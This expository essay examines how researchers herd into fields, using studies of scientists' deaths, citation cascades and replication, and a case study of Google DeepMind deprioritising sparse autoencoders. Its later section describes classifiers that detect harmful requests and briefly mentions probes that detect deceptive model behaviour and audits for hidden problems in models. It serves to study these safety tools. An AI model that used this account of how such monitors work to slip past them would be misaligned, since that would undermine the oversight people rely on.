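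Losses were larger, about 12%, for co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's. They were also larger when the star was highly cited, but not when the star was especially well funded. Co-authors whose star had ties to grant panels didn't lose more than others, which suggests that access to money wasn't the main loss. Former students didn't lose more either. The researchers conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they can't rule out that some stars had helped their co-authors with journal editors.

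The co-authors' total output fell much less than collaborators' output in the stars' own subfields. Many collaborators may therefore have moved to other topics instead of giving up research, although the two studies use different samples and measures. Either copying or dependence could explain such a move.

The theory of information cascades doesn't predict that researchers will suddenly leave a field when its leader dies. The leader's choice of topic gives followers as much information after the death as before, so someone who joined because of that choice has no new reason to leave. A decline among collaborators is therefore weak evidence of copying, and a field that carries on unchanged may still be in a cascade. Deaths are better evidence of what leaders do while alive, such as supplying ideas or deterring challengers.

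### When following a leader is sound

Copying a leader can also benefit the copier if the leader has a record of being right. Loans have clear outcomes, which research topics rarely do. Dambanemuya, Wachs and Horvát (2023), in *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online*, examined 27,624 loans made between 2005 and 2008 on Prosper, an American website where many individuals each fund a small part of a stranger's loan. Prospective lenders could see the latest contributions to a loan and look up each contributor's history.

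The researchers measured herding by how closely the size of each contribution tracked the sizes of the few before it, on a scale from −1 to 1. They measured a lender's record as the share of the loans he or she had previously backed that borrowers repaid. Herding by itself did not predict whether a borrower would repay. When the model also took account of the lenders' average record, the effect of one unit of herding on the log-odds of repayment was

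−3.45 + 5.96 × (average record).

Herding had no association with repayment when the lenders' average record was about 58%. It was associated with more repayment above that level and less below it. For a loan with a herding score of 0.2, the odds of repayment are about 16% higher than with no herding if its lenders' average record is 70%, and about 9% lower if their record is 50%.

The lenders' record mattered far more than herding. Without herding, raising the record from 50% to 70% roughly doubles the odds of repayment, and adding herding to the model barely improved its fit. Dambanemuya and colleagues also averaged the record over everyone who contributed to a loan, so the model doesn't directly show that the lenders being copied were the ones with good records. Lenders may sometimes have contributed similar amounts because they judged the loan alike, not because they copied each other.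 The result fits the common-sense view that copying is only as good as the people copied, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

A leader's judgement can be checked against later, independent work, much as a lender's can be checked against whether the loans were repaid. A leader might have a record of findings that other laboratories reproduced, methods that outsiders still use, or warnings about a topic before its failures became public. Dated predictions would be the best evidence, like the bets that experts placed before the replication projects. Citations are a poor substitute because followers produce them, and because the papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that held up.

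Even a suitable record would be short. Prosper lenders made about 69 contributions each on average, whereas a scientist may make ten major judgments on a topic in a career. Someone who guesses, with an even chance of being right each time, will get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time, but will get at least 48 out of 69 right, a similar success rate, only about once in a thousand tries. In a field of a hundred such guessers, about 17 would get seven or more out of ten right, and colleagues might well choose their leader from among them. A good record on one kind of question also may not carry over to another, so a biologist who is good at picking experiments isn't necessarily good at judging which theory will last.

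### Checking a leader's influence without a death

Scientists also stop leading a field while they are still alive, and an observer can watch whether work on their topics continues without them. The best cases are departures unrelated to the topic, such as those caused by illness, a family move or a spell as a university administrator. If a leader leaves after losing faith in the topic, that is a signal about the evidence, and colleagues who leave afterwards may be responding to the leader's reasons as much as to the leader.

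Sabbaticals are usually too short for their effects to show up in publications, so new projects and grant applications are a better guide. When a leader changes employer, money and junior staff often move too, so it helps to look separately at groups that lost people and groups that had only read the leader's work.

| What happens after the leader goes, with no new result | Most likely explanation |
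|---|---|
| Mainly the leader's collaborators stop working on the topic | They depended on the leader's ideas, money or staff |
| Groups with no working tie to the leader stop too | They were copying |
| Newcomers arrive with ideas from other fields | The leader had deterred them |
| Little changes | The topic has independent support, or people carry on from habit |

Critics say that the field of interpretability, which studies how AI models work internally, followed one admired researcher. The second row would be the most informative for judging a claim like this.

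These patterns need a comparison with similar topics whose leaders stayed, because some of the people who leave a topic after its leader's departure would have left anyway. Students are an obvious group to watch, but *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) finds that mentees eventually gain more impact from new topics of their own than from their mentors' main topics. Similarly, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) finds that during the deep learning era, researchers who stayed closest to their own earlier work drew fewer citations than others who published on the same topic, in the same year and at the same venue.

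Scandals are poor tests of whether researchers follow the evidence or a leader, because a scandal discredits both at once. Piero Anversa led research on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells until other laboratories failed to reproduce the results. Journals retracted more than 30 papers, Anversa had to leave Harvard, and citations to the subfield fell. Nobody can tell from these events how many researchers responded to the failed replications and how many to the loss of the leader.

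Observers can look at who cites the work without waiting for a leading scientist to die. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) tracked 28,504 biomedical subfields taken from the study of scientists' deaths. They used co-authorship to estimate how socially distant each subfield's authors were from the people citing them. They defined a collapse as one of the steepest two-year drops in citations, and about 16% of the subfields had one. The odds of a collapse were 74% higher for subfields whose work circulated narrowly (one standard deviation below average) than for those whose work circulated widely (one above). Collapse was also more common where stars had written a larger share of the papers.

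A narrow circle of citations is a warning sign, but not proof of copying. Kang and colleagues point out that small, dense groups may be necessary to start risky projects, and that a bubble can grow out of sincere enthusiasm. A narrow circle is more worrying when the topic is old and heavily cited, because outsiders have had time to take it up and have not.

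## When many papers rest on few independent findings

Two hundred papers that repeat a claim may rest on dozens of experiments or only a handful, and their reference lists can look much the same either way. The only way to find out is to follow the citations back to the data, as Greenberg (2009) did for a single medical claim in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*.

### Following one claim back to its data

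Inclusion body myositis is a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects older people. Beta-amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. By 2007, at least 200 journal articles had stated, as likely or certain, that muscle fibres in inclusion body myositis also produce beta-amyloid and that the protein injures them. This belief guided both research and treatment trials.

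Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, searched PubMed for every English-language paper that might discuss muscle disease together with beta-amyloid, the larger protein it comes from, or the RNA for that protein. He found 766, of which 242 discussed whether these molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle. He extracted every statement on the question and every reference cited for it, 675 citations in all. He then sorted the papers by whether they contained data on the question, and the citations by whether the sentence around them supported the claim. A colleague checked his work on 17% of the papers, including all those with data.

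Greenberg compared ten papers that reported their own data. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data. The four papers included no count of affected fibres, and their chemical tests could not reliably distinguish beta-amyloid from its parent protein.

The other six papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories that together examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the laboratory behind the four supportive papers and reported that the parent protein and its RNA also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so finding them in inclusion body myositis shows little about its cause.

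Later authors cited these ten papers 214 times, and 94% of the citations went to the four supportive ones. That is about 50 citations per supportive paper and two per critical one. Researchers who built animal and cell models of the disease cited the supportive papers 31 times and the critical ones once. The laboratory that had produced evidence on both sides never again cited one of its own critical papers, although it cited other data papers on beta-amyloid 104 times. Authors therefore seem to have passed over the critical papers because of their findings rather than who wrote them.

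Such neglect need not be deliberate. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* describes how its author left a contrary twin study out of talks for a year or two, despite knowing the study well and having worked with the researchers who wrote it. Many authors in Greenberg's network may never have heard of the critical data, because no review article mentioned those data.

Reviews also made the support look much larger than it was, a process Greenberg calls amplification. He counted citation paths, which are chains of papers that each cite the next. If a review cites the four supportive papers and ten later papers cite the review, the literature gains 40 paths from later papers to the data, but no new data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. Four reviews by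 one research group lay on 95% of all paths.

Some tentative claims came to be cited as fact. One data paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. Some version of this claim about timing appeared in 27 papers, and nine of the 37 citations given for it led to papers that didn't discuss timing. In another case, researchers had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation of the main claim.

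Greenberg found the same habits in grant proposals. He obtained nine that the National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight of them contained one-sided citation or invented support.

Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade. In the simple theory, a public contrary result should break a cascade, because everybody is assumed to see it. Here the contrary results were public for more than a decade, but hardly anyone cited them. When Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the equivalent critical data, five of the six critical papers became authorities in the citation network alongside the supportive ones.

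He did no experiments on the disease, so his analysis can't show that the claim was false. The analysis also depends on how he interpreted each sentence. The wider dispute continued, and in 2015 Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues, in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, placed inflammation before degeneration. But anyone who judged the claim by the number of papers endorsing it would have mistaken one laboratory's work for the findings of a whole field.

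### Whether independent teams are right more often

Greenberg studied a single claim, chosen for its importance to patients, so that study can't show how often overlapping research misleads scientists. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined tens of thousands of claims that a chemical raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. One such claim is that benzo(a)pyrene, a pollutant found in smoke, lowers the activity of the gene SLC22A3.

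They took the claims from a database that curators had compiled from journals, and compared them with the results of L1000, a programme in which robots expose human cells to thousands of compounds and record how the genes respond. L1000 tests compounds in bulk, so its results don't depend on what journals will accept or what a research community expects. The two sources had 51,292 claims in common, from 3,363 articles.

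A claim counted as replicated if the gene's activity in L1000 moved in the claimed direction. When the researchers paired claims with shuffled results, 50.3% replicated by chance. With the actual results, 55.6% did. The rate was 60.4% for effects that were consistent across different cells, doses and durations, and the rest of the analysis used only these. Claims that mostly rested on one paper beat chance by 19%, while claims with about seven supporting papers beat it by 45.5%, so extra papers do add evidence on average.

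Danchev and colleagues took 2,493 claims that each had several supporting papers. To find out when those papers add the most evidence, the researchers measured how much they overlapped. For each pair of papers, they divided the number of shared authors by the total number of different authors. If one paper has four authors, another has five and three people worked on both, there are six different authors and the overlap is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. A claim's independence score is 1 minus the average overlap across all its pairs. The researchers calculated similar scores for methods and reference lists.

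They measured centralisation with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero when every author has written the same number of papers on a claim, and rises as a few authors account for a larger share of the papers.

| Feature of the papers behind a claim | Odds of replication at the feature's highest value, relative to its lowest |
|---|---|
| Independence of authors | 6.3 times |
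| Independence of methods | 6.3 times |
| Independence of reference lists | 5.5 times |
| Centralisation | 0.36 times |

These associations are large, but they compare the extremes of the sample and take one feature at a time. Suppose a claim from the least centralised community has a 75% chance of replicating, or odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.36 gives 1.08 to 1, or a 52% chance, for the most centralised community. When the researchers put all the features into one model, centralisation and the amount of support accounted for most of what the other features had predicted. They estimate that a widely supported claim studied only by a centralised community is about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

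Pairs of papers with an author in common also agreed more often. They reported the same direction of effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs with no shared author, so disagreement was about ten times as common between separate teams. A second paper from the same team will nearly always agree with the first, so its agreement is weak evidence.

L1000 is an imperfect benchmark. Lim and Pavlidis (2021), in *Evaluation of connectivity map shows limited reproducibility in drug repositioning*, searched L1000 for the closest matches to the gene responses that an earlier version of the database had recorded for 588 combinations of compound and conditions. The correct compound ranked in the top 10% of results only 17% of the time. Random errors of this kind would pull every group's replication rate towards 50%, so they would tend to hide the association with centralisation rather than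 create it.

Effect strength is a bigger worry. Lim and Pavlidis found that stronger effects were easier to reproduce, so a drug with strong effects might attract many separate teams and also replicate well, even if having separate teams made no difference. Danchev and colleagues' fuller models adjust for how much each effect varied across conditions, but this probably removes only part of the problem.

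*Detecting signal from science* (Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2020), a follow-up on claims about how genes affect one another, similarly reports that these claims were more often correct when more separate communities had studied them, and less often correct when the papers shared authors, institutions and references. Publication in a top journal or by top scientists did not predict correctness, although in the earlier study claims from prominent journals had replicated somewhat more often. The follow-up shares two authors with the earlier study and also uses L1000 data, so by its own standard it is only partly independent.

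### Why people overcount repeated evidence

Overlap would do little harm if people allowed for it. A reader who knows that four papers come from one laboratory can discount them. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2017) model people who instead treat each earlier person's opinion as if it rested only on that person's own evidence.

Suppose people report their beliefs in turn, everyone sees all earlier reports, and each person adds them to his or her own evidence. If s₁ is the first person's evidence and a₁ the first person's report, and so on, then

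- a₁ = s₁
- a₂ = s₂ + a₁ = s₂ + s₁
- a₃ = s₃ + a₂ + a₁ = s₃ + s₂ + 2s₁
- a₄ = s₄ + a₃ + a₂ + a₁ = s₄ + s₃ + 2s₂ + 4s₁

The third person counts the first person's evidence twice, because the second person's report already includes it. The fourth counts it four times, and the count doubles with each person after that, so the tenth gives the first person's evidence 256 times the weight of their own. Each weight is the number of routes by which a piece of evidence reaches someone, and these routes are much like Greenberg's citation paths. When people see fewer of their predecessors, there are fewer routes, and early mistakes should matter less.

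In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2019) tested this prediction on 1,040 online workers. In groups of 40, participants guessed one after another which of two equally likely answers was correct, and earned money for being right. Each had a private clue that pointed to the right answer 69% of the time. Participants also had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess in 130 sparse groups, and a 75% chance in 130 dense groups.

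The researchers had decided in advance to look at the last eight people in each group. In the sparse groups, these people were 8.7 percentage points more accurate than a private clue alone. In the dense groups, they were only 4.1 points more accurate, even though they had seen about three times as many guesses. Perfect reasoners in the dense groups would have been right at least 96.8% of the time by that stage, but the participants were right only about 73% of the time.

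Misleading early clues seem to have done more harm in the dense groups. Each misleading clue among the first eight people lowered the last eight people's accuracy by 2.5 points more in the dense groups than in the sparse ones. This is weak evidence, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if density made no difference. The evidence that the last eight people's gains differed between the sparse and dense groups is stronger, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

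A second experiment supports the explanation that people overcount. This time the first 32 people in each group guessed without seeing anyone else's guess, so their guesses were independent. Seeing more of these guesses helped later participants, who were right 68.2% of the time when they saw about a quarter of them and 72.5% of the time when they saw about three-quarters.

Written sources can mislead people in the same way. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave some participants four invented articles predicting that Japan's economy would improve and one predicting that it would not. When the four articles quoted four different experts, participants were 15 points more confident in an improvement, on a 100-point scale, than people who read one article on each side. When all four quoted the same expert, they were 13 points more confident, which was not significantly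 different from the result with four experts. Participants generally remembered which experts they had read about, so they hadn't simply missed the repetition.

People may get better at telling repetition from independent support as the repetitions increase. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed participants up to ten social media posts about genetically modified crops. Confidence levelled off after the first few posts when they all cited one expert, but kept rising when they cited different ones. None of these participants were scientists reading in their own field, who may know which papers come from the same group. Greenberg's network suggests that this knowledge isn't always enough.

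### Counting the independent evidence for a claim

An observer can check how much evidence lies behind an apparent consensus in four steps:

1. **Trace the claim to its data.** Write the claim down precisely, collect papers that state it, and follow their citations through any reviews until they reach data or run out. Note where a guess became a fact.
2. **Count separate data sources.** Treat papers that reuse the same patients, samples or measurements as one source.
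3. **Compare authors and methods.** Work out how much the remaining sources overlap, for example with the shared-author calculation above.
4. **Look for contrary findings.** Search by subject, because supportive papers may not cite them. Then compare how often later authors cite the findings on each side.

The first step is slow because few papers link a claim directly to its evidence. *Micropublications* proposes a format that would record these links, so readers could follow a network of claims back to the original data and methods.

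A standard statistical formula shows how much overlap can matter. If n findings are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of r, together they are worth n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r] independent findings. Ten findings with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. Even a thousand with that correlation would be worth slightly less than two. Readers can't determine r from a reference list, but the formula shows why one new team with a different method may add more than many further papers from the original team.

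When a field changes direction, the check applies both to the claim that justified the old topic and to the negative result that turned people against it. In AI research, for example, an observer could check both the superposition hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent more features than they have neurons, and later criticisms of the methods built on it.

Citation counts can mislead at the fourth step, because authors also cite out of courtesy or habit. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, mention an estimate, based on how misprints spread, that physicists copy 70–90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. Their own study suggests that the resulting distortion is usually small. Authors who cited a paper together with another that discussed it summarized it only 0.06 points less faithfully, on a scale from 1 to 5,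 than authors who cited it alone. Greenberg's case is therefore probably more extreme than most.

A contrary paper may also get few citations because it is old or hard to find. Lerman, Hodas and Wu (2017), in *Bounded Rationality in Scholarly Knowledge Discovery*, found that physicists favour papers that are recent, already popular and easy to find. A fair comparison would match the contrary paper with a supportive one of similar age from a similar journal, much as the retraction studies did.

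Shared methods are a weaker warning than shared authors, since a whole field may use one technique because it works best. The warning is more serious if nobody has tested the technique on cases with known answers or checked its results with a different one, because a flaw in it could then affect every paper. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* uses a mathematical model to show that even repeated confirmation doesn't guarantee that scientists will settle on the truth.

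A claim may rest on one source because it is new or unpopular. In the drug and gene data, 89% of claims had support from only one paper, which alone does not indicate herding. Copying becomes a more likely explanation when many authors treat such a claim as settled and don't cite existing contrary data.

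## Why one team stopped prioritising sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would give lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, and SAEs had been their most popular tool for more than a year. The team published its reasons, including a test with disappointing results, and critics replied in public, so an observer can check the timing and the reasons. But researchers can also herd into a topic, and a team that had joined a fad would have good grounds to leave, so the reasons for taking up SAEs matter as much as the reasons for dropping them.

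### Why researchers took up SAEs

A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, which its layers modify one after another. Researchers first tried to understand this activity by studying neurons, the individual units inside each layer. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

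The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets a direction in the space of neuron activity instead of its own neuron. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, but suppose a network uses three, 120 degrees apart. A later layer can read a feature by measuring how far the activity points in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. If two features are active at that strength, each reads only 0.5, and if all three are, they cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Thousands of neurons have room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, so the interference is much smaller.

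In symbols, the hypothesis is that the activity x is a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is a feature's direction, each a is its current strength, m is larger than the number of neurons, and most of the strengths are zero at any moment. An SAE is a second network that tries to recover this sum. Its encoder converts x into a much longer list of feature strengths, z. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

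‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then work out what each feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. They don't have to decide in advance what to look for, so an SAE might reveal a concept that no one had thought to test for. The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would produce a complete and accurate list of the concepts in a model, which researchers could check for dangerous ones.

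Two groups reported in 2023 that SAE features in language models were easy to interpret, and many others followed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Most work of this kind measured progress by proxies for understanding, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's activity. These proxies are easy to compute and improve, which may have attracted researchers whether or not SAEs were useful.

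Doubts about SAEs were public early on. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a model's activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality, but guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

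Google DeepMind's interpretability team was already committed to SAEs by April 2024, when it published a progress update listing its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team credited Anthropic's monthly updates as the inspiration for its own, but it didn't simply accept Anthropic's advice. When it tried a training technique Anthropic had proposed, the technique did worse than the older one until the team modified it. The team adopted only one of Anthropic's suggestions from a later list. This is good evidence that the team assessed the details of the method for itself. It is weaker evidence that the team chose the topic independently, because finding a better way to train SAEs doesn't show that SAEs are worth training.

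### Whether the case for superposition rested on one circuit

Sparse autoencoders make most sense if superposition is real, and the field may have accepted superposition on thin evidence, as Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original example with Chris Olah in 2019. In a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in InceptionV1, a feature that detected cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons that detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out.

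Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another circuit of that kind, and he knows of no other published example. He blames the other confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on faults in its design and on weak tools. When he retrained the model with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

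On this view, most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job.

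The widely held belief in superposition traces back to a single circuit, much like the muscle-disease claim that Greenberg investigated, but it also had other support. Small networks trained on artificial data develop superposition, which shows that it can happen, though not how often it happens in large models. The DeepMind researchers also had some evidence of their own. Nanda's reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, describes how, before SAEs took off, they tried and failed to work out how a language model stores facts. They did find many more facts than neurons, and took this as further evidence of superposition. There was also a rival reading, since *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* sets out three ways a neuron could have several jobs without superposition.

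*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, tested the claim about neurons in more detail, using one large language model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised subnetworks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some had several unrelated ones.

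In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) challenged how far this result extends by measuring how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each fragment of text rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That makes large models laborious to study neuron by neuron, but it doesn't show that individual neurons have unrelated jobs, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% estimate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, provide more direct support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

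Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, SAEs may still be useful. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which has to carry information for all the later layers. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. DeepMind's SAE test used the residual stream.

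If the field did misread the original circuit, copying need not be the reason. The people who discovered it misread it too, so a careful colleague might well have reached the same conclusion independently. An error looks much the same in the literature whether many people make it independently or copy it from each other. The heavy investment in SAEs could also have been a sensible gamble, since a small chance of a very large benefit can justify work on a method that nobody has yet shown to be useful. In the DeepMind team's March 2025 announcement, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues say the investment was most justified by the hope that SAEs would transform everything else in interpretability.

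### The test on harmful requests

The DeepMind team reasoned that if SAEs would ever be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something possible that simpler tools did not. It tested them on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, and compared them mainly with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It learns the weights from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

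A probe can pick up the wrong cue. If all the harmful examples are instructions and some of the harmless ones are questions, it may learn to detect question marks. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to help. They thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would rely on concepts like danger or violence rather than accidental cues, and so cope better with unfamiliar requests.

The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others. The test examples came from different collections and included ways of disguising requests that were absent from the training data. They also included harmful requests that looked innocent and harmless ones that looked harmful. The score was the probability that a classifier rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

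| Classifier | Familiar requests | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's own activity | Perfect score | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training examples | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Within 0.002 of the first row | About 0.05 below the first row |

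The last row suggests that the SAE had lost some relevant information. The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because it had trained them on general text instead of real conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs on conversations from scratch did no better.

The size of the remaining gap is open to interpretation. In their summary, the researchers describe the 20-feature classifiers as distinctly worse, but in the detailed account they report that using five or more features largely closed the gap. They were surprised that the classifiers with few features lost more accuracy than the linear probe when moved to unfamiliar requests, because they had predicted the opposite for good SAEs.

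SAEs did help the team check its data. One of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar cues before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, although they think they could have found the cues by other means.

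They also admit that the result has several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or they may have represented the accidental cues just as well as the real ones. Better training might fix some of these problems but not others, so the test can't show whether the method could become useful.

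### A broader test by some of the same people

A much broader comparison gave a similar result, which suggests the problem was not limited to one task. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had run on the front page. They tested SAE classifiers in conditions that should have favoured them: very little training data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

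For the first two conditions, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on practice examples. They then asked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options would improve the researcher's results on new examples. On average, it made no meaningful difference. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse overall. In a direct comparison with a standard linear classifier, an SAE classifier was no better when labels were wrong and often worse when the test data was altered.

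In one test, the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The relevant SAE feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French, because it had learned the English phrase rather than the idea.

The researchers also looked into an earlier Anthropic result that slightly favoured SAEs. Anthropic's classifiers had used information from the whole text, while most of their own had used only the last fragment. When they let the SAE classifiers use the whole text, the share of tasks that SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the competing methods a good way of using the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAEs with a weak competitor.

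One exception involved a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many of which were mislabelled. A single SAE feature judged the mislabelled sentences much better than an ordinary classifier did. Kantamneni and colleagues call their work one data point and not a verdict on SAEs. They note that even a model's true concepts might give a classifier only a small advantage.

This study isn't fully independent of DeepMind's. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. The DeepMind post has eight authors and the study has five, so two of the 11 different authors are shared, an overlap of about 0.18 by the measure Danchev and colleagues applied to drug claims. This figure understates the connection, because Nanda was the study's main senior author and provided its direction. Both teams also mainly tested the same family of models, with SAEs that DeepMind had trained.

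### The team's stated reasons

Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also pointed to three failures reported by other groups. Kantamneni's group had found that SAEs gave no advantage in classification. Another group had tried to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge by altering SAE features, and simpler methods had worked better. A third had built AxBench, a test of how well different methods steer a model's behaviour, and SAEs had again done worse than simple methods.

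Arthur Conmy, who signed the DeepMind announcement, was also an author of the forgetting study, so two of the three failures involved members of the team. AxBench came from outside the team, as did a study at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE-based ones. The team was therefore responding to several sources of evidence, though there were fewer sources than papers.

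The timing fits evidence-driven updating. The forgetting study appeared in 2024, the other two early in 2025, and the announcement followed in March. The team was also not obviously following a leader. Anthropic, whose updates the team had once taken as a model, published new work on a method closely related to SAEs at about the time of the announcement. Conmy called that work exciting but still held that SAEs had achieved less than the field's investment warranted.

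The team also gave reasons that are hard to copy. It described its own data, the unexpected question-mark feature and its failed attempts to rescue the method. It listed evidence in favour of SAEs, including some success in image generators and in auditing models for hidden problems. It also said it might return to SAEs if researchers made progress on their main flaws.

In an exchange on X that outside interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied beneath the announcement, Nanda said members of the team disagreed about how much the harmful-request test should count. Conmy had become more pessimistic about interpretability as a whole and had moved towards other work. Nanda's doubts were mainly about SAEs, based on failed applications, defects such as missing features, and how contrived the few successes seemed. If the team had been repeating one leader's argument, its members would probably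 have agreed more closely.

Nanda also described the team's own test as "a more emotionally salient" factor than the others. This is believable, since people tend to remember their own failed experiment better than someone else's. The published list of reasons may therefore not show how much each one influenced the decision, and a team that had already lost enthusiasm could have written the same list afterwards.

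### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

Marks argued that the harmful-request test had little to do with the main claims for SAEs. Even if an SAE perfectly broke a model's activity into understandable concepts, a classifier that used only a few of those concepts might do no better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe. Marks thought the test instead examined whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, the failure counts against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

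Marks was responding to Nanda's earlier remark that people had originally hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody was looking for, represent those concepts cleanly, and account for everything in the model's activity. Nanda had granted that the first hope was still promising, but said the test bore on the other two, because a clean and complete set of concepts should have done better at detecting harmful intent. He replied to Marks's objection that he would have been satisfied if SAEs had come a close second, but the large gap suggested that they had not found the right concepts. He added that if people want to justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should be able to detect harmful intent.

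The disagreement is about how likely the linear probe was to win even if SAEs worked well. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the probe would win 95% of the time if SAEs had failed to find the model's concepts. On a view like Marks's, it might still win 80% of the time if they had succeeded. The likelihood ratio is then 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, so an observer who was 50% confident that SAEs had failed would become only 54% confident. If Nanda thinks the probe would win only 40% of the time against successful SAEs, the ratio is about 2.4 and the same observer would become 70% confident.

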